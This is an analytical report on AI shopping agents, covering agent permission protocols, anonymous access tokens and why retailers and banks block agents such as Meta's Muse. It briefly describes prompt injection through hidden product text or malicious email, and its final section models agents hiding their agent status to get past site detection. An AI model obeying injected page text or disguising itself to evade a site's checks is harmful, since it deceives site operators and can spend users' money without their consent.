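*Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, reports that the protocol's first draft offered only two levels of access, reading and writing. Version 1.0 allows finer permissions. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, includes a sample file with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and managing addresses. The file marks changes to orders as irreversible.

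Even these permissions are broader than a mandate, because permission to change orders doesn't identify one order or set a price. PyTorchKR reports that signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, are still on Poppy's roadmap. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an extension that provides part of this. The company proposes an important action, the user approves that exact version, and the agent confirms it. If the company changes the proposal, the old approval doesn't cover the new version.

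Sierra states that Poppy is enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four still had files for version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used them. Four files from the week of the release don't show which version most Shopify shops have, but they are a reason not to assume that agents can do business with every shop that has a file.

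In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, the consultant Neely (2026) welcomes an open standard but objects that it doesn't establish "who answers when the agent gets it wrong". He also expects most customers to accept whatever permissions a company recommends. If he is right, the company that sets the defaults will in practice decide much of what customers delegate.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

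A clear breach of a numerical limit is the easiest to catch. If the customer allows $130 and Muse tries to spend $150, a shop or bank that checks the customer's mandate can refuse. The limit also has to cover repeated orders, or Muse could buy a $120 pair every day until Friday without breaking it.

Other breaches are harder to detect because each order looks valid. Akamai gives the example of someone who tricks an agent into using several accounts to buy many products during a sale. The shop might have proof of the agent's identity for every order.

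An agent can also serve its user badly while staying within its grant. Ginny Fahs of Consumer Reports cites studies in which a product's position on the page, or claims written to appeal to language models, swayed agents' choices. If Muse buys a $128 pair because of such a claim when a better pair costs $90, the purchase passes every check. Dazza Greenwood, who co-wrote the 2025 framework, raised an agent's duty of loyalty at the same webinar. Consumer Reports concludes that companies can log identity and consent but have no agreed definition of loyalty to check against.

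### Shared accounts

Suppose two parents and a teenager share one shop account, with one parent's card saved in it. The teenager asks the family's agent to buy shoes and taps "approve" on the shared tablet. The shop may receive a correct sign-in, a valid approval and a working card, all in the name of a parent who knows nothing about the order. OAuth can connect the agent to the account but can't identify which family member is using the agent.

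The same problem affects information. If one parent lets an agent read past orders, the agent may find the birthday present the other parent bought. After a separation, an agent that one partner connected may keep its access until somebody remembers to revoke it.

Business accounts have a partial solution, because companies already assign different powers to different employees. PyTorchKR describes how Mercury's customers can ask an agent to request a transfer, which Mercury sends only after the request passes the account's approval policy. A household could have a similar rule, such as requiring a parent to use their own phone to confirm any order over $50. But each person would then need a separate sign-in, which many families avoid by sharing an account.

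### Tasks with no payment

A single-use card can't limit an agent that cancels a flight, changes a delivery address or closes an account, because the agent doesn't use the card for these tasks. The customer also has no card payment to dispute afterwards. Poppy's account permissions suit these tasks better if the company separates harmless actions from serious ones. For example, permission to "change bookings" could let an agent cancel a whole trip as well as choose a window seat.

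Some companies may also ask for little proof. Turkish Airlines' Poppy service lets an agent retrieve a booking with a reservation code and a surname, according to PyTorchKR. Airlines have long accepted these from people, but both appear on paperwork that a colleague or relative may have seen, so they don't prove that the passenger sent the agent. Before making an irreversible change such as a cancellation, an airline could message the passenger directly and wait an hour, so that she could stop an agent she hadn't sent.

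## Anonymous tokens as an alternative to identification

Signatures and mandates let the shoe shop identify either the agent provider or the customer. Cloudflare helped develop signed requests, but it argues in *Moving past bots vs. humans* that most visitors shouldn't have to identify themselves.

Cloudflare argues that site owners want to stop attacks, keep a crawler's load in proportion to the readers it sends back, and know whether anyone is gaming their advertisements. It concludes that a visitor's load and intent matter, rather than whether the visitor is human. That applies to the shoe shop, which would happily sell to Muse, but it applies less well to an online poll. Cloudflare also acknowledges that a site funded by advertising needs people to see the ads.

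Cloudflare then divides the traffic into two kinds. A search company's crawler sends millions of requests, expects little privacy and gains from being recognised, so it can sign its requests. People and their assistants each send a few requests, from many different places. Cloudflare sees "no meaningful difference" between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand, and argues that both need anonymity. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a note from the web standards body W3C, gives this some support by counting any software that acts on web content for a person as a user agent, which works for that person just as a browser does.

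The comparison is fair for a single booking, though the buyer will probably give up her anonymity at checkout anyway. It is weaker for a whole day's activity. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) contrasts a person who makes one request every ten seconds with an agent that might make five in one second, fifty times the rate.

The argument for anonymous tokens is that visitors should prove good behaviour instead of identity. In practice, they mostly prove that they have stayed within a limit on requests. This helps control load but does little to reveal intent, because a thief who tries one stolen card at a shoe shop stays within any reasonable limit.

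### Decentralized, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare also describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralized, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The web today is decentralized and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return with a new account. Signing in through another service makes visitors accountable, but that service learns which sites they use. A system that is both anonymous and accountable would probably need rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of none that is widely deployed.

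Cloudflare offers no proof of the trilemma, and its own plans conflict with a strict reading of it. The company calls decentralization mandatory on the open web and hopes to build something private, open and accountable, which would combine all three of the trilemma's properties.

Whether an anonymous system can be accountable depends on what "accountable" means. If a site must be able to find out who abused it, no anonymous system qualifies, however centralized. If abuse only has to have consequences for the visitor, a site can take away an anonymous credential that is hard to replace. Suppose a site accepts credentials from 20 organisations, each good for 100 requests an hour. Someone with accounts at all 20 can make 2,000 requests an hour, and still has 19 credentials after the first is blocked. With a single organisation, he would have 100 requests an hour and no second credential. More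 issuers therefore make each block less effective, but a site can choose how many to accept, so the trilemma describes a real trade-off rather than an impossibility.

### How Privacy Pass works

Cloudflare has accepted anonymous tokens since 2019. They use a protocol called Privacy Pass, which dates from 2018 and, according to Mozilla (2026), originally spared users of the anonymity network Tor some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It has four roles:

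- The client holds the tokens and presents them. Here, that is Muse.
- The attester checks something about the client. Meta could do this, because its users sign in, and could allow each of them 100 tokens an hour.
- The issuer signs tokens for clients that pass the attester's check.
- The origin is the site, which decides which issuers to trust and what a token is good for.

One organisation can fill several roles. Cloudflare suggests AI companies as attesters because they would have a reputation to lose. An issuer could stop trusting a company that let its users have too many tokens.

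To get a token, Muse picks a random serial number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised number. Muse then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The cryptographer David Chaum developed this technique, called a blind signature, in the 1980s.

An example with small numbers shows why it works. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. After each calculation, everyone divides the result by 33 and keeps only the remainder.

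1. Muse picks the serial number 5 and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 7 to its secret power: 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28. It returns the 28.
4. Muse divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14. The token is the pair (5, 14).
5. The shop raises 14 to the public power: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the serial number, so the signature is valid.

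Raising a number to the secret power undoes raising it to the public power, so signing turns the 2³ in the disguised number back into 2, which Muse can divide out.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28. If the shop later shows it the token (5, 14), the issuer can't tell which past request the token came from. A serial number of 16 with a blinding factor of 13 would also have produced 7, and every other usable serial number has a blinding factor that gives 7 too. The issuer's records therefore fit every possible token equally well, even if the issuer and the shop are the same company. Real systems use keys with more than 600 digits. They also scramble the serial number before signing, so that nobody can make up a signature and work backwards to a number that fits it.

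The serial number prevents copying. *Cryptography Engineering* (2026), a blog on applied cryptography, explains that giving every user an identical credential would hide people perfectly, but a thief could copy one credential for any number of bots. With serial numbers, the shop keeps a list of those it has seen and refuses any repeats.

The cryptography ensures only that the token itself can't connect a user's visits. Cloudflare notes that IP addresses, cookies, accounts and timing still can. If Muse collected a token and redeemed it a second later, the timing alone might link the two events.

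Privacy Pass works at scale, with billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mainly for services that hide users' addresses. But each token can be used only once, and getting one with the most widely used method takes about half a kilobyte of data. A site also can't withdraw tokens after misuse. If a client gets 100 tokens and attacks the site with the first two, the other 98 still work, because nothing shows that they belong to the same client.

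### Credentials that last longer

Two newer designs address these limits. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer signs once, and the client can create tokens from that credential, up to a fixed limit. The client uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a site that a token comes from a valid credential without revealing anything else. Muse could use the same ARC at many sites, and they couldn't link its visits.

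Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) add a balance to the credential. On each visit, Muse proves that its balance is high enough, and the site deducts credits and returns a new credential with a new serial number. A site that becomes suspicious can deduct more, and one that is sure of an attack can end the credential's use by not returning a new one.

The balance has to stay hidden, because otherwise a site could give one visitor an unusual balance, such as 937, and recognise her by it next time. The client proves that the hidden balance isn't negative by proving that it can be written in binary digits. A balance of 12, for example, is 8 + 4, and a sum of powers of two is never negative.

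Cloudflare timed its own versions of these designs. Issuing one ARC for 1,000 uses took the server 1.35 milliseconds, about 70 times faster than issuing 1,000 single-use tokens of a quick kind. But the server also has to check every use, and that takes longer with the newer designs. Adding both steps together for 1,000 uses puts single-use tokens ahead:

| | Single-use tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
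| Uses | One | Up to a fixed limit | Until the balance runs out |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal after misuse | No | No | Yes |
| Server time for 1,000 uses | 0.16 seconds | 0.74 seconds | 1.79 seconds |

The case for the newer designs therefore rests more on what they can do than on speed. ACT's one-at-a-time rule would slow down an agent that opens ten product pages at once. Both designs also require the site to hold the issuer's secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites on Cloudflare's network. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists Cloudflare and Google as exploring ACT to limit requests from AI agents.

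### Private Access Control Tokens

Anonymous tokens still require someone to vouch for each visitor. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan with Shopify and the makers of the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers to let many different sites vouch for visitors. Trouton (2025), of Google, had already put the proposal on a W3C group's agenda in December 2025.

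Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gives the fullest account of this approach. It reasons that bots do harm through volume, so a site only needs to know that each visitor is within a limit. A limit works only if it is tied to something an attacker can't cheaply get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

Suppose the shoe shop has been turning away VPN users, and the customer pays for a VPN. In PACT, her VPN company acts as an Anchor and issues tokens called Endorsements to her browser. At the shop, the browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential with a hidden balance. A Moderator, normally the shop itself, raises or lowers that balance as she browses. If she has no Endorsement, she can get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or signing in, so she is no worse off than now.

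The shop learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. This protects her privacy, since her list of subscriptions could reveal a lot about her and might even identify her. But it also means the shop can't give visitors with a strong Anchor a higher starting balance, so it has to set everyone's to suit the weakest Anchor. Nor can it see directly which Anchor let an attacker in. To address this, Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which a group of servers would combine into a score for each Anchor without reading any single report.

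Mozilla describes two ways for agents to take part. An agent can carry its user's Credentials, and the user bears the consequences of the agent's actions. For Muse, those Credentials would have to reach a browser on Meta's computers. Alternatively, Meta could run an Anchor and vouch for its agents itself. Mozilla argues that sites could then decide how to treat agents by choosing which Anchors to accept, without a separate detector, but this is only partly true. A shop that accepts Meta's Anchor can't use the token to tell Muse from its other visitors, and a shop that refuses it would still admit agents that carry their users' Credentials.

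Cloudflare and Mozilla describe the proof slightly differently. In the announcement, Cloudflare writes that sites with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'" will issue the tokens, which will show "that a human is in the loop". Mozilla more modestly describes a visitor within a limit. That fits the design better, since a business can buy a VPN subscription for a program. Mozilla's description also weakens the complaint in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT doesn't cover agents acting with no person in the loop, since the operator of such an agent could vouch for it.

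PACT remains a proposal. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in London in May decided that AI agents in browsers count as user agents, and moved the technical work to a project called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE). Its drafts of July 2026 cover the architecture, the protocols and how browsers would carry the tokens. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) defines two protocols for Endorsements and three for Credentials, and expires on 7 January 2027 unless revised. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE but states that this does not make it a working group.

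Search Engine Journal reported at the end of July that PACT wasn't live. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* (2026) reports that in August Microsoft began testing a setting in a pre-release version of Edge that lets one site accept a CAPTCHA solved at another. Prosopo calls this the same design pattern as PACT, but Microsoft's test isn't known to use PACT, and MobileSyrup (2023) had already described a very similar setting in Edge for Android. Prosopo, which sells CAPTCHAs, also points out that Apple isn't a PACT partner. Without Safari, a shop would have to keep another check for many iPhone users.

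### Anonymous tokens for bots

PACT is mainly for browsers. Rescorla and Barnes apply similar methods to bots in their April 2026 draft, as an alternative to signatures that name the operator. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) warns that such signatures would let sites shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid.

In the draft, a bot's operator first registers with an attester, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The attester then issues a signed statement. At each new site, the bot gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has such a statement, along with a code calculated from the statement, the site's name and the current time period. The code is different at every site but stays the same at one site until the period ends, so the site can refuse a second application without learning who is applying. The bot then gets an ARC with a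 limit that the site chooses. The first proof takes the most computation, but the bot makes it only once, and the proofs it sends with each request take less.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site can limit bots and require them to meet an attester's conditions, but can't block one particular bot or audit what it did. They also warn that abuse such as credential stuffing becomes harder to spot. Two bots can pool their allowances if they visit different sites, and an operator can register several times if registration is cheap.

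The design only partly helps a consumer group whose bot checks what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. The shop couldn't single out that bot. But if an attester vouches only for bots, the shop would know it was serving a bot and could show all bots a different price. Ideally, Rescorla and Barnes would have people and bots use compatible tokens. A July revision of their draft moves the design onto MoLE, the system behind PACT.

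### Personhood credentials in an agent's hands

A site can't tell from any of these tokens how many people are visiting. A customer with a VPN, a newspaper subscription and an old email account could hold three Endorsements, which is harmless in a shoe shop but would let her vote three times in a poll. To address that case, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in *Personhood Credentials* in August 2024. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, and its holder uses a different pseudonym at each site. The poll's operator can refuse her second vote but can't trace her activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

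Adler and colleagues expected people to use agents and suggested that a credential could show that an agent acts for a real person. But a credential that Muse presents shows only that a person obtained it, not that the person is visiting the page themselves.

For a poll that may be enough, since each person still gets one vote, though Muse might choose how to cast it. It isn't enough for a dating site, whose members want to know that they are talking to a person. A check at sign-up would be of little use there, so the site would have to check for a person during the conversation.

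Agents can also increase a site's total traffic even when each person stays within a limit. Suppose 10,000 customers visit a shop's website in an hour, and each may open 100 pages but usually opens ten. The shop gets 100,000 page views. If every customer instead sends an agent that compares all the shoes, the shop could get a million page views without anyone exceeding the limit. The shop could lower the limit, but that would also stop the few people who look at 50 pairs themselves.

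Delegation carries a risk for the customer too. If a malicious page tricks Muse into attacking the shop, she loses the balance on her Credential. She would find it hard to appeal, because the shop can't connect any of its records to her.

### Farmed and resold tokens

The customer can usually sell any token she can lend to Muse. The security blog rud.is (2026) predicts markets in PACT tokens, with brokers who pay people for them and criminals who collect them from hijacked computers. Sites would then depend on issuers to spot dishonest applicants, and outsiders would see less of the problem.

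PACT's supporters can reply that a token only has to make abuse expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a credential costs $1 on such a market and allows 100 requests. Testing a million stolen passwords would take 10,000 credentials and cost $10,000, which may be more than the passwords are worth. A scalper who needs one credential for each of 50 concert tickets would pay $50, a small part of the profit. The cost can therefore deter abuse that needs enormous numbers of requests, but not abuse in which each request is valuable.

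A credential's design can also limit sharing. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) points out that an ACT credential works for only one request at a time, so a hundred buyers couldn't all use the same one at once. A stricter idea, which Pomcor's *Credential Sharing* attributes to the cryptographer Anna Lysyanskaya, is to tie the credential to a biometric such as a fingerprint. If the site checked the fingerprint at every use, the customer could no longer sell her credential, but she couldn't give it to Muse either.

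### From option to requirement

At first, a token would only spare its holder a CAPTCHA. The rud.is post describes how tokens could eventually become necessary for browsing without anyone deciding to require them. As more visitors carry tokens, sites learn more from a missing one, and each site has reason to be a little stricter with visitors who have none. The losers would include archives, security researchers, feed readers and people with unusual browsers. They might also include Tor users, the people Privacy Pass originally helped.

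Cloudflare concedes that a system that lets visitors prove things about themselves can become one that requires them to. It replies that sites already block shared addresses and demand accounts, and that without anonymous proofs they will rely on fingerprints and logins. This is a good reason to prefer tokens to logins, but it doesn't stop the process that rud.is describes. Mozilla's fallback to CAPTCHAs helps only as long as sites keep offering them. The rud.is post calls for an explicit promise that sites won't penalise visitors without tokens, but the protocol can't enforce it.

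Cloudflare and Mozilla want many token issuers, with each site free to choose among them. As with signed agents, though, most small shops would probably leave the choice to their security company. Public oversight of issuers would also be difficult. Prosopo points out that an issuer never sees the tokens it signs, so it could publish how many it had issued but not a log of them.

### Checks on the device

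Issuers that want to stop farming may use device attestation, in which a chip that the manufacturer controls proves what software a device is running. Google proposed this for the web in Web Environment Integrity and abandoned it in 2023. Apple has used it since 2022 for Private Access Tokens, its own version of Privacy Pass. Prosopo describes PACT as relying on attestation too, but Mozilla explicitly rejects that approach in its description and proposes subscriptions and accounts instead.

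Mozilla objects that attestation lets manufacturers decide which devices and software may use the web. With Web Environment Integrity, sites could have admitted only browsers on an approved list, making it virtually impossible to launch a new browser. An agent that someone wrote for herself and ran on an old Linux laptop would face the same barrier. With PACT, her newspaper could vouch for her whatever software she used, provided her agent could handle the tokens.

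Attestation doesn't fully prevent farming either. Cryptography Engineering notes that the security chips in Android phones range from very good to poor, and that an attacker needs to break only a weak one. If a credential is reusable and anonymous, the attacker can then copy it without limit, and no site can tell the copies apart.

Cloudflare proposes judging any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, could still build their own device and browser, use any operating system and get access to the web. If attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, it writes, "we should stop." But Cloudflare can't decide that for everyone. Apple's tokens already work in Safari, and a site with a farming problem may prefer them to an Endorsement from a newspaper.

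## Why websites refuse, charge or admit agents

Signatures, mandates and tokens give a site evidence about an agent, but the site doesn't have to serve it. A site may turn an agent away because the business has decided to, or because its defences against thieves and scrapers block the agent by mistake. Either way, the customer sees a failed order. Engineers can fix a mistaken block, but a deliberate refusal lasts until the business changes its policy or the agent's provider accepts its terms.

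### September to December 2026

Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked the agent over security, privacy and transparency concerns. Amazon complained that Muse entered its store, captured customers' credentials and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or that Meta ran it. When Muse tried to shop there, a pop-up window now stated that it was not authorised. Shopify, by contrast, welcomed Muse, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026).

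Five days before that report, on 15 September, Cloudflare changed its defaults. On new domains that join its service, it now blocks training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses another setting. Cloudflare (2026) counts as an agent any automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf", whether it operates a browser or only fetches a page for a chatbot. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) reports that some people suspected Cloudflare's defences of disrupting Muse, and that Cloudflare replied that it had no precise data to share. The new default may have added some blocks, but it applies to new domains, so it can't by itself explain trouble at a site as old as eBay.

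Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge at length, lists Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy among the partner retailers that let Meta's Muse shop on their sites. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report of 6 October that checks for human visitors were obstructing agents even at Walmart. In mid-October The Verge reported that banks, an airline and Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, had refused agents. The table combines these reports with the companies' statements in 24matins and in InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026).

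| Company | What happened | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse; users report that Grok, Dots and Instinct can't use the store either | Yes, for Muse |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts, citing security | Yes |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence | Yes |
| Delta | Acts against unauthorised automation and has no arrangement for agents to book | The policy is, but Delta didn't confirm blocking particular agents |
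| United | Forbids bots without written permission | The policy is |
| eBay | Forbids unauthorised agents; some users report suspended accounts | The policy is |
| Walmart | A human check stops Muse, though Walmart is a partner | No |
| Cars.com, Amtrak | Users report that agents stopped working | Unknown |

Walmart is the clearest case of a company blocking an agent by accident. Its site sometimes asks visitors to press a button to confirm that they are human. This interruption can make the check fail, and the site then ejects Meta's assistant, Muse, even though Walmart has agreed to serve it. Walmart said it hadn't built these checks to block the assistant. Its partnership with Meta doesn't prevent the problem unless the detector can also recognise Muse, for example by the signatures that Meta began to test later that month.

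The users' reports about Cars.com and Amtrak are weaker evidence. An agent can stop working because the site has blocked it, but also because the site has redesigned a form or the agent's maker has changed its software.

On 21 October Walmart announced tools that let AI agents shop for customers. With its "Agent Profiles", a customer can require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Walmart keeps these purchases separate from the customer's personal orders. Amazon was still blocking agents on 10 November, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026). *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reported in December that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from. Neither shoppers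 nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks those products.

### Why robots.txt didn't cover Muse

Meta treats Muse's web browsing as the user's own activity, as Manic (2026) pointed out in September in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*. Meta disclosed this only in an engineering post. Site owners can use robots.txt to ask bots to stay out, but in Meta's view the file doesn't apply to Muse, just as it doesn't apply to a person using Chrome.

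Muse isn't unusual in this. Fox (2026) finds in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers, but that most programs that fetch a page at a user's request ignore it. She advises sites to have the server check the user-agent string and refuse those programs with a 403 ("forbidden") code. That works only on programs that identify themselves in the string, which an agent in an ordinary browser doesn't do.

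Meta's view has some merit, because nobody expects a person's browser to read robots.txt before opening a page. But a site owner who wrote a rule for all bots probably meant it to cover software that reads pages while its user is away. Robots.txt wasn't designed to settle this question. Fox expects an industry standard for the file in early 2027, but that won't settle the question either, because it will let sites opt out of AI training, which is different from an agent like Muse buying shoes for its user.

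### Passwords and hijacked agents

Amazon's complaint that Muse captures passwords and Meta's assurance that the agent can't access them directly can both be true, although TechSpot sees a partial contradiction between them. Meta describes a secure store that holds the passwords users provide and that the AI model never sees, so Meta's system has the passwords even though the model doesn't.

That design protects against a model that repeats a password where it shouldn't, but one company would still hold many people's passwords, which would make it a valuable target. Storage can't be the whole objection, though, because customers already keep their Amazon passwords in password managers run by other companies. Muse also uses the password to sign in from a data centre, which would look much the same to Amazon as a thief's bot signing in.

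A secure credential store also doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which a language model treats text on a page as an instruction. Suppose a seller hides a line in a product description that tells agents to order three of the item. An agent that has already signed in can obey without revealing a password. An agent could also read a malicious email and later act on it at the customer's bank, so the bank would be exposed even if its own pages contained no malicious text.

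This danger is real in principle, but there is no good public figure for how often it leads to losses. The studies Consumer Reports cited show that text on a page can sway which product an agent chooses, which is far less serious than getting the agent to empty an account.

Banks have the strongest case for refusing agents, because a wrong transfer does more harm than a wrong grocery order and may be harder to undo. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, said in October that some agents move money by using customers' shared credentials and reading the screen. He called these methods unsafe, and InternetUA reports that the bank tries to block them. He also warned that customers who share their credentials may be liable for what an agent does.

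Barnum objects to a method of access, though, and a bank could offer a safer one, as Mercury does with its approval policy for transfers. A large bank might need longer to build and test something similar, so its refusal in October 2026 doesn't show that security is a pretext. If the bank still doesn't offer agents limited access in a few years, the security argument will be harder to believe.

Amazon's complaint about transparency is weaker. Amazon may sincerely want agents to identify themselves, but those that did still wouldn't be allowed to shop there. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's account of Amazon's suit against Perplexity, reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site. Under those terms, Muse would not have been allowed to sign in and buy anything even if it had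 announced itself on every page. Amazon has also refused ChatGPT-User, which does give its name. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against it in November 2025.

### Server load

Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, accepts that AI bots can slow a site down or take it offline, and that some sites can't afford the necessary upgrades. She mainly discusses bots that crawl pages to train or operate AI models. Agents that operate a browser probably accounted for under 1 percent of the AI traffic that DataDome counted in September.

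Server load is therefore a poor reason for a shoe shop to refuse Muse today. It could become a better reason as agents multiply, but even then a site could limit how fast an agent makes requests instead of refusing it.

### Advertising, add-ons and idle deposits

Forbes suggested, according to TechSpot, that Amazon blocked agents to protect its advertising revenue, because an agent would go straight to the best match and ignore sponsored products. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the year before the block, around a tenth of its revenue, but didn't give protecting that income as a reason.

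That idea is plausible but unproved. A product's position on the page can sway an agent's choice, so a sponsored place at the top might still work on Muse. But sellers might not pay as much to influence a program, and Amazon has no experience from which to estimate how much they would pay. Cloudflare's defaults are better evidence that advertising affects access, because they block agents only on pages with ads. That limit would make little sense if the concern were stolen passwords.

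Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, argues that airlines sell upgrades, baggage and seats while a customer books, and would lose that opportunity if an agent did the booking. An agent could still pay for baggage if the passenger wanted it, but the airline would lose the chance to persuade her to buy extras she hadn't planned on.

Banks earn money from deposits that customers leave in accounts paying no interest. Citi and Bank of America worry that agents would move this money to wherever it earns the most. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in such deposits, and Huxiu calculates that paying 1.5 percent on all of it would cost them about $24 billion a year. The actual cost would be lower, because many customers keep the money there to pay bills and wouldn't move it for 1.5 percent. But paying that rate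 on even a tenth of the deposits would cost $2.4 billion a year, which is still a strong incentive to keep agents out.

A website's incentive to block agents doesn't prove that it blocks them for that reason. A bank that feared only theft and a bank that feared only losing deposits would both block agents that use customers' passwords. But if they were offered a secure agent that can move money, the bank worried about theft would have no reason to refuse it, while the bank worried about deposits would have even more reason to.

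### The customer relationship and the site's own assistant

Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not "the back end of the internet". A shop at the back end ships the goods, while another company learns what the customer wants and decides which shops she hears about. That company can later charge the shops for her business or send her elsewhere.

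Walmart's low conversion rate inside ChatGPT is some evidence that a shop gains from having customers on its own pages. Booking and Expedia face much the same loss if agents keep customers off their pages, but Huxiu reports that Booking refuses agents and Expedia works with them, so neither can be certain that refusal is the better way to keep its customers.

Amazon also has its own assistant to protect. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon made Alexa for Shopping part of its search bar by default in May. Four months later, Amazon blocked Muse, whose users shop without using that search bar.

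Another Amazon tool, Buy for Me, does to other shops roughly what Muse did to Amazon. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery and doesn't use Amazon, received a flurry of orders around Christmas 2025 because Amazon had copied her listings and was buying from her for its customers. She didn't mind until people complained about the orders, because the listings didn't always match her products.

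An Amazon spokesman told Forbes that third-party shopping applications "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon's Buy for Me operated more openly than Muse did, since the email addresses on Burzio's orders ended in "buyforme.amazon", but it didn't meet the second requirement, because she hadn't decided to take part. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but this inconsistency suggests that it isn't applying a general principle about consent.

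### What a refusal costs the site

Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, reports that Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Perplexity made a similar argument in 2025, when Amazon demanded that Comet stop buying for its users. It accused Amazon of "bullying" and wrote that "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers", according to techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend*, adds that agents stop sending customers to a site that blocks them, without complaining to it. Ginzburg runs an AI company, and he, Meta and Perplexity all have a commercial interest in this argument.

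Their argument assumes that the customer won't come back on her own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop earns $8 on an order placed by an agent and $12 when the customer visits in person, because she sees advertisements and adds a pair of socks. If the shop blocks the agent and a share r of customers then buy in person, it earns an average of $12r per blocked order. Blocking therefore earns more when 12r is greater than 8, which happens when more than two thirds of customers come back.

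Many people would probably open Amazon themselves if Muse couldn't, but few would go looking for a small shoe shop they may never have heard of. This could explain why Amazon refuses Muse while Shopify, whose merchants are mostly much smaller, invites it. As customers get used to having an agent shop for them, though, fewer may be willing to visit a retailer like Amazon themselves when it refuses their agent.

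### When hiding pays

When a website refuses an agent, the agent's provider can have it hide, meaning that it gives no sign of being an agent and relies on its browser to look ordinary. The table shows how this could work at a large shop where three quarters of blocked customers come back, so the shop earns $9 for each declared agent it blocks. All the numbers are invented.

| | Agent declares itself | Agent hides |
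|---|---|---|
| Site admits declared agents | User gains $10, site $8 | User gains $7, site $7 |
| Site blocks declared agents | User gains $0, site $9 | User gains $7, site $7 |

The user gains $7 from using a hidden agent because the site's detector stops three in ten hidden agents. The site has to pay for more detection and deal with more disputes, which reduces its earnings from a hidden agent to $7 as well, whatever its rule for declared agents.

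If the site admits declared agents, the agent does best to declare itself. But the site can then earn $9 instead of $8 by blocking it. Once the site does so, the agent does better by hiding, and both end up with $7. Both would do better if the agent declared itself and the site admitted it, but neither gains by changing first. The agent would lose its $7 by declaring itself while the site still blocks declared agents, and the site would earn nothing extra by admitting them while agents are still hiding.

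As long as a site blocks every declared agent, users gain more by hiding their agents unless the detector is perfect or being caught carries a penalty. Even if the detector stopped nine in ten hidden agents, a user would still gain an average of $1 by hiding and nothing by declaring.

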